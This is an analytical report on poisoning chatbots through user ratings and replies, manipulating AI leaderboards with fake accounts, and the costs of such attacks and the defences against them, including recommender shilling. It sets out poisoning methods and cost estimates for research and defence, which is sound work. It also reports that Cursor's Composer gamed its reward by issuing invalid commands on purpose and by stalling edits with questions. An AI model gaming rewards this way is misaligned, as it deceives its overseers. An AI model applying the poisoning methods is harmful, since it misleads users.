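An answer counted as poisoned if it scored 0.4 or above. Subtle influence could add at most 0.3, so an answer had to repeat the false claim to some extent to count. This kept answers with only a suspicious tone from inflating the attack's measured success, but the test may have missed slanted answers that affected users without stating the claim.

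Invented facts hardly appeared by this measure until half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and then in only 16% of answers. A lone user could not practically supply 5,000 of a developer's 10,000 ratings. The workshop poster by Hilel and colleagues reports 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news, also with a large amount of training data.

A model can fail a multiple-choice test but pass an open-ended one because multiple choice only compares the listed statements. Suppose training raises the probability of a false sentence from one in a billion to one in a million, while the true alternative has a probability of one in ten million. The model will now choose the false sentence every time on the multiple-choice test, but it will almost never write that sentence in answer to an open question.

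The multiple-choice results could still matter to someone who asks a chatbot to check a rumour or choose between two versions of a story, because the conversation already contains the false claim. Nobody has measured how often a poisoned model would mislead people in this way.

The attack worked much better with insecure code, which appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after only a few hundred poisoned ratings. One likely reason is that the model could already write the insecure version, which differs from the safe one by a single setting, whereas it had never seen a description of a Wag before the attack. If this explanation is right, operators should worry less about one user planting invented facts and more about one user shifting the model from one thing it already does to another, such as between two ways of writing a program or two well-known brands.

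### How far the experiment resembles a real service

Hilel and colleagues tested the whole attack on one small model and a handful of claims. They repeated the baseline tests with DPO instead of KTO, and they conclude in their workshop abstract that the effects persist under both methods. But the effects with DPO were only 11% and 5%, so KTO seems much easier to attack this way. That is awkward for developers who collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which suit KTO better because DPO needs pairs of responses.

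They did not test a reward model, although Meta's published method for using hearts depends on one. An invented animal would be hard to plant through a reward model, because the chatbot would almost never mention it in answers to ordinary prompts and so would earn no reward for it.

The researchers also did not test a production system. They warned the major providers about the attack and acknowledged that commercial filters may already block it. None of the providers appears to have responded publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether such filters exist.

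Earlier work showed that an attacker may not need to rate answers. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, considered a developer that collects users' prompts, has the model answer them and scores the answers with its own reward model. Their attacker submits prompts chosen to produce toxic answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. When 1% of the prompts were the attacker's, answers containing a chosen keyword became up to twice as toxic. Removing the rating buttons would not stop this attack, because the scores come from the developer's reward model.

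Some users already reward bad answers without an apparent plan to change the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The user may just have been pleased that it worked, but a developer who trained on the conversation would still reinforce the rule-breaking.

### Learning from replies and live use

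Developers and researchers have begun to train on signals other than thumbs. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on what users type next, such as a complaint that an answer was too long. Their method shows the model the user's reply and recalculates how probable each word of its original answer would have been:

signal for a word = ln(probability with the reply in view / probability without it)

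If a user's request for a more formal email lowers the probability of "Hey" from 20% to 5%, the signal is ln(0.25), or −1.39, and training makes the word less likely next time. If the user replies on an unrelated subject, the signal is close to zero.

A model trained this way learns quickly. In one test, another model simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adjusted.

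A written reply carries far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so it could be a more efficient way to mislead a model. If a user falsely "corrected" a true answer and the model believed them, the method would make the words of the true answer less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that the method can't by itself distinguish honest signals from hostile ones. However, they tested it with preferences about how to answer rather than with false claims. A model that recognised a correction as false might learn little from it.

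The 50-exchange result also came from a model that learned from only one user. If every user has a separate copy, a hostile user can damage only their own. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains personal agents during use, from replies, corrections and explicit feedback. A hostile user could attack others through such a system only if what it learns from that user reaches a model other people use.

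Cursor already retrains its coding model, Composer, on rewards derived from users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. An attacker could try something, test the new version the same day and adjust. This removes one of the main difficulties of manipulating thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the months-long wait to learn whether anything changed.

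Each round uses billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, so one person's share would normally be tiny. If a session averages 20,000 tokens, one billion tokens come from 50,000 sessions, and 100 hostile ones would make up 0.2%. Cursor also runs each version through a set of coding tests before release, which should catch a version that writes broken programs. But code that skips a security check usually works, so ordinary tests might miss it. Developers should therefore also test for known insecure coding practices.

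Jackson and colleagues found that Cursor's model, Composer, exploited flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, which spared it a penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, which Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often the model edited code. Jackson and colleagues do not discuss hostile users, but a person who understood the same flaws could presumably exploit them too, though there is no public test of this.

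### What happens if the developer samples the ratings

The result with 100 poisoned ratings assumes that all 100 enter training. A large service may collect far more ratings than it uses. If the developer picks ratings at random, the attacker has to submit, on average:

ratings submitted = ratings needed in training / share of ratings used

With 1% sampling, getting 100 submissions into training takes 10,000 on average. The number that gets through varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10, so 10,000 submissions would fall short almost half the time. For a 95% chance of getting at least 100 through, the attacker would need about 11,800. The last column of the table assumes the attacker uses only thumbs-up ratings and the model gives the false statement 43% of the time, as GPT-5 did.

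| Share of ratings used | Submissions for 100 on average | Submissions for a 95% chance of 100 | Average conversations for the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 230 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,170 | 2,300 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 11,800 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 118,000 | 230,000 |

An attacker who also gives thumbs-down ratings to ordinary answers can use every conversation, so they would need only 10,000 conversations at 1% sampling. At 30 seconds each, that is about 83 hours of work, which one person could do by hand in a few weeks if the service allowed it. A script would be faster, and limits on each account would force the attacker to buy more accounts.

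Sampling means the attacker has to submit more ratings, but it doesn't lower their share of the data. In this example, the developer would draw about 10,100 ratings from roughly a million, and the attacker would have supplied 1% of both. Hilel and colleagues used no more than 10,000 clean ratings in that test, so it is unknown whether 100 ratings from the attacker would still be enough in a much larger training set.

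The protection also depends on the sampling being random, and balancing a dataset by topic can undo it. Suppose a developer keeps up to 100 ratings on every topic to get wide coverage. An invented animal would be a separate topic with no honest ratings, so the attacker's first 100 submissions would all be kept.

Removing near-duplicates before sampling would help, since the experiment appears to have filled its quota by repeating a short list of false statements. An attacker could reword the statements, but would have to write thousands of variations or get another model to do it. A developer could also discard ratings on answers that mostly copy a statement from the prompt, but this would remove some honest ratings on tasks such as proofreading.

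A campaign of 10,000 ratings on one narrow topic should be easy to spot before the ratings are sampled. If the topic normally gets about 100 honest ratings a month, the campaign would outnumber them a hundred to one. After 1% sampling, about 100 campaign ratings and one honest rating would remain, which could pass for a small but popular topic. Developers should therefore count ratings by topic before sampling.

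## What an attack costs, and how account limits raise the price

If a service counted only ten ratings a month from each account, an attacker would need 1,000 accounts to get 10,000 false ratings counted in a month. Those accounts would cost $100 at 10 cents each, or $20,000 at $20 each. Many operators can make a campaign cost more than the attacker stands to gain, even though few can make one impossible.

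### The cost formula

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of an attack on a leaderboard:

total cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of learning to recognise models

An action is a battle or a vote. The number of accounts needed is the number of actions divided by the number the site allows per account, rounded up. The last term is a one-time cost, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate at up to $440. They assume that the attacker buys 50 answers to each of 200 prompts from each of 30 models. Fifty answers to one prompt cost about 13 cents from a proprietary model and 5 cents from an open one, which comes to $2.20 per prompt across all 30 models.

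The table applies the formula to the simulated climb from fifth place to first, which took 206,000 battles. The limit of 100 battles per account and the price of $3 per account are assumptions for illustration.

| Setting | Recognising models | Accounts | Actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | $440 | about $0 | about $0 | $440 |
| 100 battles per account | $440 | $6,180 | about $0 | $6,620 |
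| 100 battles per account, and every prompt must be new | included in actions | $6,180 | $453,200 | $459,380 |

With no limits, the attacker needs only one account and spends almost all the money on recognising models. With an account limit, the attacker needs 2,060 accounts, which make up 93% of the cost. If every prompt must also be new, the attacker has to train a classifier for each one, which makes up nearly 99% of the cost. The trader in Castle's example could spend up to $10,000 before expecting to lose money, so the account limit alone would not deter them.

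The $453,200 estimate is probably far too high. It assumes that a classifier works for only one prompt, but Min and colleagues' more general classifier also worked on new prompts. Even at $2.20 each, the 4,000 prompts used to train it would cost only $8,800. Its lower accuracy would require some extra battles, but these would cost far less than the difference between the two figures. Huang, Nasr and colleagues also concede that requiring new prompts may not work if a model has a recognisable watermark.

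Some attackers could spend less than $440. A researcher at Castle asked Arena several versions of a question about winning on Polymarket and soon noticed that Google's answers tended to begin with the word "Winning". The test was small and informal, but it was free because Arena reveals the models' names after each vote.

The cost of accounts depends on whether the limit resets. If each account could take part in 100 battles a day, it could take part in 3,000 over a month, and the attacker would need only 69 accounts, costing $207. A daily limit is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a gambler who acts the day before a market closes than to a developer who can wait.

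Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest that a site could set a much lower limit based on how much honest people use it, such as the median. Their data had 1,670,250 votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 per user. With a permanent limit of four battles per account, the attack would take 51,500 accounts and cost $154,500 at $3 per account. But a limit at the median would eventually stop up to half of the honest users from voting, including the most active voters.

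The cost of an attack depends as much on the number of battles as on the price of accounts. Arena shows new and leading models more often. If the target were one of these and appeared in 10% of battles, the attacker would need about 31,000 battles instead of 206,000, and the accounts would cost about $940 instead of $6,180.

### Why fake accounts are the root problem

Limits on each account work only if an attacker can't easily open more accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed how hard this is to ensure. He considered a network of computers that interact only by exchanging messages. Without a trusted authority to certify identities, a newcomer can prove that it is separate from the others only by doing something that one computer couldn't do for two identities at once, such as solving a hard puzzle within a time limit.

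Such a test still lets an attacker pose as more participants the more resources they have. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so someone with 1,000 times as much computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can solve any number of puzzles one after another, each under a different name. A chatbot company can't meet that condition, because people sign up whenever they choose.

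Douceur also considered letting accepted members vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs 100 members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets 100 fake identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with a single ordinary computer can get many identities accepted if honest members run their tests at different times. In a network of 10,000 honest members, the attacker could pass the tests of 100 members under one name, then those of another 100 under a second name, and so on until it had 100 accepted identities.

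A chatbot company is better placed than the computers in Douceur's network, because it can act as the authority that decides which accounts to accept. But it doesn't know who its users are, so it usually relies on checks by an email provider, a phone company or a bank. Douceur warned that a system relying on someone else's checks can become insecure when those checks change for unrelated reasons.

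A trusted authority is the only defence that could eliminate fake identities completely, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*. In practice, someone has to check manually or in person that nobody registers twice, which is expensive for a large system and a heavy burden on users who only want to rate a chatbot's answer. The authority also has to find and cancel stolen identities.

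### Why social networks don't solve it for chatbots

Haifeng Yu and colleagues designed SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008) to limit fake accounts without a central authority. Both use a network in which people link to others they know. An attacker can freely link fake accounts to each other, but has to deceive an honest person to get a link to that person. Both methods assume that these deceptive links are few and that honest people are well connected to one another.

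In SybilGuard, each account traces a long path through the network, link by link. Every account on the path uses a fixed random rule to match each incoming link to an outgoing one, so two paths that arrive by the same link also leave by the same one. One account accepts another if their paths cross. Honest accounts' paths usually cross because they run through the same well-connected part of the network. Fake accounts' paths can get there only through the deceptive links, and paths that enter by the same link merge. This limits how many fake accounts each deceptive link can let in.

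In a simulated network of a million people, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 fake accounts per deceptive link. SybilLimit, which uses many short paths instead of one long one, accepted about 10 per link, so an attacker with 50 deceptive links could add about 500 fake accounts.

Neither method suits a chatbot, because its users don't talk to each other. The company could ask them to list their friends, but few people would do that just to rate answers. Many people also accept friend requests from strangers, so an attacker might be able to link fake accounts to many honest users. Companies do know which accounts share a device or an internet address, but that is evidence that one person may control several accounts, not that anyone honest would vouch for them.

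### Logins and phone checks

Requiring a login is no burden for most honest users, because they already have an email or Google account. It adds little to the cost of an attack unless the email provider has strict checks of its own. Someone who owns a web domain can create any number of addresses on it, even if the site refuses temporary addresses. A login also discourages people who want to ask private questions, and Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous. A leaderboard that adds a login may therefore measure different conversations than it did before.

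Operators can make accounts harder to replace by setting a minimum account age. TTS Arena, which ranks speech generators by public vote, accepts votes only from people whose accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, are at least 30 days old, according to TTS Arena's *Voting*. This shuts out newcomers for a month and stops attackers who haven't planned ahead. But Castle points out that a gambler could keep a stock of old accounts and reuse them for each bet. If the 2,060 accounts in the example were used for ten bets, they would cost $618 per bet.

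A phone check requires a working number, but many businesses sell access to numbers for this purpose. They receive the text message and pass the code to the buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025) tracked daily prices in this market for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

Between July 2024 and July 2025, verifying an account with a phone number cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Verifying 2,060 accounts would cost about $10,200 with Japanese numbers but $206 with British ones. If a site accepts numbers from any country, an attacker can use the cheapest,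 so higher prices elsewhere don't protect it. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial", according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

Sellers can charge so little partly because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. They recover the cost of the card from sales for popular services such as Facebook and Telegram, so sales for other platforms are mostly profit. A small chatbot site can therefore be cheap to attack even if few people want fake accounts on it.

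The cheapest phone numbers don't always work. When the University of Cambridge team tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller's numbers and more than 90% of the time with another's. Much of the difference came from whether the numbers were virtual, which platforms can often recognise and block, or on physical SIM cards. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts, a 26-cent number that worked 21% of the time would cost $1.24 per verified account. Operators can raise the price by blocking virtual numbers, but this would also shut out honest people who use them. Any phone check also excludes people who have no phone or don't want to give their number.

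Prices in this market may rise. In April 2025 the United Kingdom became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that many sellers use. The prices above come from before anyone could measure the law's effect.

Phone checks don't protect ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use the chatbot. It requires one only to create a first API key, a code that lets a program use OpenAI's models.

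### Paid accounts

Counting ratings only from subscribers would raise the price much more. The supplement company in the earlier threat model had 200 accounts and a few thousand dollars a month to spend. At 10 cents each, its accounts would cost $20 in total. If each needed a subscription at an assumed $20 a month, they would cost $4,000 a month, which would take most or all of that budget. Accounts that shared a payment card would also be easier to link to each other.

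A company that counted only subscribers' ratings would ignore everyone who uses the free version. Subscribers may want different things from a chatbot, so the model could become worse for most users even without an attack. It might be better to collect ratings from everyone but require support from some paying accounts before a new pattern in the ratings can affect training.

Attackers can also buy accounts that already have a good reputation. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes online shops that sell accounts in bulk, including one that sells Google advertising accounts for between £5 and €300 and promises "high trust". These aren't chatbot accounts, but they show that sellers can supply established accounts as well as new ones, and that an account's history doesn't prove who controls it now.

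### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. OpenAI's *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* explains that the company uses game-like ones to reduce spam and automated use. Requiring a CAPTCHA for every battle would make each action more expensive. If a solving service charged $2 per thousand (an assumption), 206,000 solutions would add only $412 to the cost of an attack. They would have to cost 3 cents each to add as much as the accounts, which cost $6,180.

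AI agents make the puzzles even less effective. In July 2025 users watched OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, tick a box to confirm that it was not a robot and continue its task. Ticking a box is easy, and the software behind it also checks for other signs of automation. But as models get better at reading screens and moving a cursor, the price of solving a puzzle will probably fall towards the cost of running a model for a few seconds.

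Harder CAPTCHA puzzles would mostly burden human users. Visual puzzles exclude some blind users, and people who use a VPN (a service that hides their internet address) tend to get more puzzles. OpenAI advises users who keep getting CAPTCHAs to check that they aren't connected through a VPN, but that doesn't help someone who needs a VPN to avoid surveillance.

TTS Arena uses a different kind of CAPTCHA, proof of work, which requires the visitor's computer to do a calculation. This is essentially Douceur's puzzle and has the same weakness. If each calculation took five seconds and the attacker used each of the 2,060 accounts for one session, one computer could solve all the puzzles in less than three hours. TTS Arena sets another puzzle if a visitor's behaviour looks risky, so a detected attacker would have to do more work.

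### Proof of personhood

A proof-of-personhood system gives each person a credential that they can obtain only once and use without revealing their name. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues these credentials after scanning people's irises. If a feedback channel required such a credential, an attacker would need a different person for every account.

The attacker could still pay people to lend their credentials. At an assumed $20 each, 2,060 people would cost $41,200. If the limit reset daily, the attacker would need only 69 people over a month, at a cost of $1,380. So even a system that proves each rater is a separate person needs a strict limit on how much each person can do.

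Accounts could still be resold even with strict identity checks. DomainTools found a Chinese-language shop selling TikTok accounts in several grades, including one labelled as having passed real-name registration. If the label is accurate, the sellers either persuaded people to register or used their identities without permission. Proof of personhood would also shut out people who live far from a place to register or refuse to have their irises scanned.

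### What Arena does

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported their attack to Chatbot Arena in August 2024, the site already had a filter for leaked model names, used bot protection from Cloudflare, limited how fast people could use it and looked for malicious users. When they published their paper in January 2025, the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a Google service that tries to identify bots. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised optional logins and statistical defences.

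In July 2025, LMArena strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, according to its changelog. The filter keeps only a limited number of votes on each of the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This is less strict than requiring new prompts, and it spares honest people who happen to ask the same thing. An attacker could still use each prompt a few times. If the filter allowed ten uses of each prompt, the 206,000 battles would need 20,600 prompts, which would cost about $45,000 at $2.20 each.

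The same update strengthened the filter for questions that try to expose a model's identity by using a language model to recognise them. This filter removes fewer than 4% of votes. In January 2026 LMArena began applying its filters more consistently and extended the one for repeated prompts to image and video rankings. In March, after moving its video ranking from the chat service Discord to its own site, Arena limited voting on each pair of videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Until then, other members could vote too, so a group could have cast many votes on a single pair.

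The text leaderboard, which is used to settle the bets, seems to have the loosest access rules. As of April 2026, Arena listed image and video comparisons among the features that require an account, but not text battles. It refused temporary email addresses and gave logged-in users higher usage limits. If people can vote on text without an account, limiting each account does little to stop an attacker, whose main expense becomes getting enough internet addresses and browsers that look separate.

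Arena also limits how often people can use each model and how often they can chat overall. It doesn't sell exemptions or publish figures for these limits. In August 2026 it was testing a daily allowance of usage credits, but exempted text and code battles. In its FAQ, Arena invites people to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. It has a good reason to allow this, since it needs millions of votes to rank hundreds of models, but it also makes an attack cheaper.

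Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a model they chose, into battles between two random models. Votes from these battles began counting in May. They are harder to fake because direct chat requires an account and an attacker would have to start about ten chats to get one battle. The change also brings in more honest votes from people who came to use a chatbot, not to influence a ranking.

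TTS Arena is much stricter and counts a vote only if the site supplied the text at random, the voter left it unchanged and nobody had used it before. Attackers therefore can't choose a prompt for which they have already trained a classifier. This rule works for speech, where voters mainly judge how human a voice sounds. If Arena adopted it, its text leaderboard would no longer reflect the questions people ask.

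Outsiders can't work out what an attack on Arena would cost today, because they don't know its limits or how many false votes its filters catch. The filters could affect the cost more than anything else in the formula. If they discarded 80% of the attacker's votes, the attacker would need five times as many battles, and the attack with 100 battles per account would cost about $31,000 instead of $6,620.

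## How fake ratings were made and caught in recommender systems

Researchers know much more about filtering fake ratings out of recommender systems, which suggest films, books or products, than about Arena's filters. They have spent two decades attacking copies of these systems and testing ways to detect fake ratings.

Most of this work concerns collaborative filtering, which uses other people's ratings to predict how much someone will like an item. The user-based version finds the people whose past ratings are most like the user's, called neighbours, and combines their ratings of the item. The item-based version compares items. If people who liked one film also tended to like another, it recommends the second to a user who rated the first highly. In a shilling attack, someone adds fake user profiles to promote an item ("push" it) or demote it ("nuke" it).

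The teaching slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* show how a single fake profile can succeed. The system must predict Alice's rating of the target item on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column gives the correlation between each profile's ratings of the other four items and hers, from −1 (opposite tastes) to 1 (the same tastes).

| Profile | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Target | Correlation with Alice |
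|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| User 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | −0.54 |
| User 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| User 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −0.72 |
| User 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −0.02 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |

Before the attack, Alice's nearest neighbour is User 2, so a system that copies the nearest neighbour's rating predicts a 2. The fake profile then takes User 2's place and the prediction becomes 5. Many systems also adjust for how generous each neighbour is:

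predicted rating = Alice's average + (neighbour's rating of the target − neighbour's average)

With this formula, the prediction rises from 2.25 to 4.25. A system that uses 20 neighbours is harder to manipulate, because the attacker has to get several fake profiles among them.

### Four kinds of fake profile

An attacker usually can't see a particular user's ratings, so the fake profiles have to resemble many users at once. To achieve this, the attacker adds filler, which means ratings of items they don't care about. The main types of attack differ in how the attacker chooses the filler.

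| Attack | Ratings of other items | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the site's overall average | The overall average |
| Average | Scattered around each item's own average | The average for each item used |
| Bandwagon | Top marks for very popular items, random ratings for others | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Top marks for one audience's favourites, lowest marks for others | What that audience likes |

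To push an item, every fake profile gives it the highest rating. To nuke it, they give it the lowest.

In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) tested the random and average attacks on data from MovieLens, their research group's film recommendation site. They added 25 to 100 fake users to 7,463 real ones, so the fakes made up 0.3% to 1.3% of the total. The table shows how many points the push attacks added to the predicted ratings of 22 target films on the five-point scale.

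| Attack | Fake users | User-based | Item-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Random | 100 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Average | 25 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Average | 100 | 1.30 | 0.47 |

Quadrupling the number of fake profiles made less difference than using better filler or attacking a weaker algorithm. The largest average attack on the user-based system raised the number of target films in a typical user's top 40 from 0.57 to about 11. Push attacks on the item-based system never raised that number to one, and one attempt to nuke films in that system with random profiles made it recommend them more often.

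The item-based system's advantage shrank when attackers designed profiles for it. Mobasher and colleagues (2007), in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, used a smaller MovieLens dataset with 943 users, where an attack size of 1% means about ten fake profiles. On the item-based system, an average attack needed a size of 10% to put the target in 30% of users' top-ten lists. A segment attack, which aims at one audience, reached about the same rate with 1%.

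*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, also tested an attack aimed at people who liked horror films such as *Alien* and *Psycho*. With 1% fake profiles, the target film's predicted rating among those users rose by 0.6 points on the item-based system. A seller would probably prefer this to a broad attack, because it puts the recommendation in front of the people most likely to buy and keeps it from those most likely to complain.

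### How detectors worked

Many early detectors measured how far a user's ratings departed from everyone else's. Williams and colleagues used this score:

deviation = sum, over the items a user rated, of |user's rating − item's average| / number of ratings the item has

A rating of 5 for a film that averages 2 adds 0.3 to the score if the film has ten ratings, but only 0.01 if it has 300. The score therefore gives the most weight to unusual opinions about items with few ratings, which are also the easiest to manipulate. Lam and Riedl's attacks on the user-based system had the most effect on recommendations of films with few ratings.

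Other detectors looked for profiles that were unusually similar to their nearest neighbours. A fake profile built from average ratings lacks a real person's odd tastes, so it may match its neighbours more closely than most real profiles do.

Williams and colleagues combined the deviation score with a measure designed to catch segment attacks. This measure is the gap between a user's highest rating and the average of their other ratings. A segment profile gives only 5s and 1s, so its gap is 4 points. They trained a decision tree, which classifies profiles through a series of yes-or-no questions, on examples of real and fake profiles. On average, it caught all nine fake profiles in the test and wrongly flagged 0.7 of 943 real users.

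At that rate, a service with a million honest raters would wrongly flag about 740 of them. Detection was also easier because the detector was trained on the same type of attack it later had to find.

A group of fake profiles can give itself away even if each one looks normal. One detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises many measurements with a few. If two thermometers always rise and fall together, the method can discard one and lose almost nothing. The detector treats each user as a thermometer and looks for a group whose ratings vary together so closely that most of its members are redundant. In effect, it tries to find the group with the largest value of:

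sum, over all pairs of users in the group, of the covariance between their ratings

Covariance is high when two users' ratings rise and fall together. The method worked very well in tests with one fake user for every ten real ones, even when the attack mixed random, average and bandwagon profiles. But the researchers gave the method the exact number of fakes to remove. An operator doesn't know that number, and guessing 100 when there were only ten would remove at least 90 honest users.

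A related method sorted users into clusters and removed the most tightly packed one, but it picked the wrong cluster about a fifth of the time. Another method examined only the neighbours involved in each prediction. On a system that nobody had attacked, it removed enough honest opinions to raise the average prediction error by about 10%.

A detector can sometimes show that something is wrong without identifying who is responsible. In *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues pointed out that an operator may then have to correct the biased recommendations without deleting any profiles.

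### How attackers adapted

The group detector worked partly because the fake profiles rated randomly chosen films, whereas real people mostly rate popular ones. Researchers acting as attackers fixed this by filling the profiles with ratings of popular films. The same team built a statistical model of how people choose and rate films, and it caught the new profiles too.

Attackers can also keep fake profiles from looking like a group by making them different from one another. Researchers tested this on a recommender that clustered similar users and had resisted simpler attacks. With fakes equal to 5% of real users, a standard average attack increased the number of predicted ratings of 4 or higher by about 10%, while an attack with varied profiles increased it by 40%. *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (Shams and Leith, 2023) introduced a detector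 that relies less on spotting similar profiles and looks for sudden shifts in the list of numbers the system uses to represent an item.

Attackers who know how the algorithm measures similarity can do far more damage. In one comparison on a user-based system, a 2% attack put the target in 3% of top-ten lists with ordinary average profiles and in 65% with profiles designed around the similarity formula. An attacker without enough data to design such profiles could start with a few ratings, see what the site recommended, and copy those recommendations into the fake profiles. This method put the target in 34% of lists.

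PoisonRec, an attack from 2020, uses reinforcement learning to try different sequences of actions from fake accounts, measure how often the system then recommends the target item, and repeat what works. The attacker doesn't need to know the recommendation algorithm but does need to see results quickly. The attack would therefore be better suited to attacking a model that retrains every few hours, such as Cursor's, than most chatbots.

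These results probably overstate what an outsider could do to a commercial site. Researchers who crawled a recommender for data could identify up to 65% of users' neighbours in a medium-sized dataset, but this wasn't enough for a successful attack.

### Fake reviews and the law

It is unclear how closely real attacks on recommenders resemble these experiments, because online retailers have been reluctant to reveal their weaknesses. Lam and Riedl did their study partly because a long-time MovieLens user was convinced that people often shilled new films there. They looked hard for signs of shilling and found none.

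Fake reviews are well documented. In 2001 Sony Pictures admitted promoting films with quotes from critics who didn't exist. Sellers now buy reviews in bulk. In 2022 Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio published a study of Amazon products whose sellers had recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. They found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, the products' average ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

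Disappointed buyers can go back to the product's page and warn others. Someone who buys a useless sleep supplement on a chatbot's advice is unlikely to go back to the old conversation and press thumbs-down, so honest ratings may do less to offset false ones for chatbots than for products.

In the United States, a rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has banned fake reviews since October 2024. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) lists the six practices it covers:

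- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection
- review websites that pose as independent but belong to a company whose products they review
- suppressing negative reviews through intimidation, or by hiding them and presenting the rest as complete
- buying or selling fake signs of influence on social media, such as followers and likes

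The penalty can exceed $53,000 per violation. Enforcement began slowly. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). The same day, the FTC set aside an earlier settlement with a company that offered an AI tool for writing reviews.

In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements it said would make children and teenagers taller. The agency alleged that employees had written fake reviews, that the company had rewarded customers for five-star reviews, and that bots had posted comments from fake profiles on its Facebook and Instagram pages. The proposed settlement was for $4 million, with part suspended because TruHeight and its owners couldn't pay the full amount. The FTC's final order requires them to pay $750,000.

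In May the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of inventing local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews of them. The government is seeking civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. In November the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including one that it suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported.

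At the maximum penalty, 200 fake reviews could cost a seller more than $10 million, whereas 200 accounts might cost $20. But the penalty deters only sellers who think they might be caught and are within reach of American courts. The rule may not cover chatbot ratings, because a thumbs-up that only the chatbot's developer can see is neither a published review nor a sign of social media influence. The FTC's broader powers against deceptive business practices might apply, but none of these cases tested that.

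### What applies to chatbots

Most shilling detectors need many people to rate the same items. In the smaller MovieLens dataset, the average user rated 106 of 1,682 films. Two such users who picked films at random would have about seven in common (106 × 106 / 1,682), and real users have more because they favour popular films. Two chatbot users will usually have no rated answers in common, because nearly every conversation is unique. The deviation score also fails when only one person has rated an answer, because that rating is the average and the deviation is always zero.

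A leaderboard is easier to check because everyone votes on the same models. Its operator can see whether someone's votes fit the models' scores, though an attacker can evade this check by consulting the public rankings. Comparing voters with one another is harder because Arena's 427 models can form about 91,000 pairs, and the average user in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' data cast only 3.5 votes. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, doesn't have this problem because many contributors rate the same notes. It can therefore use a form of collaborative filtering, which *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes.

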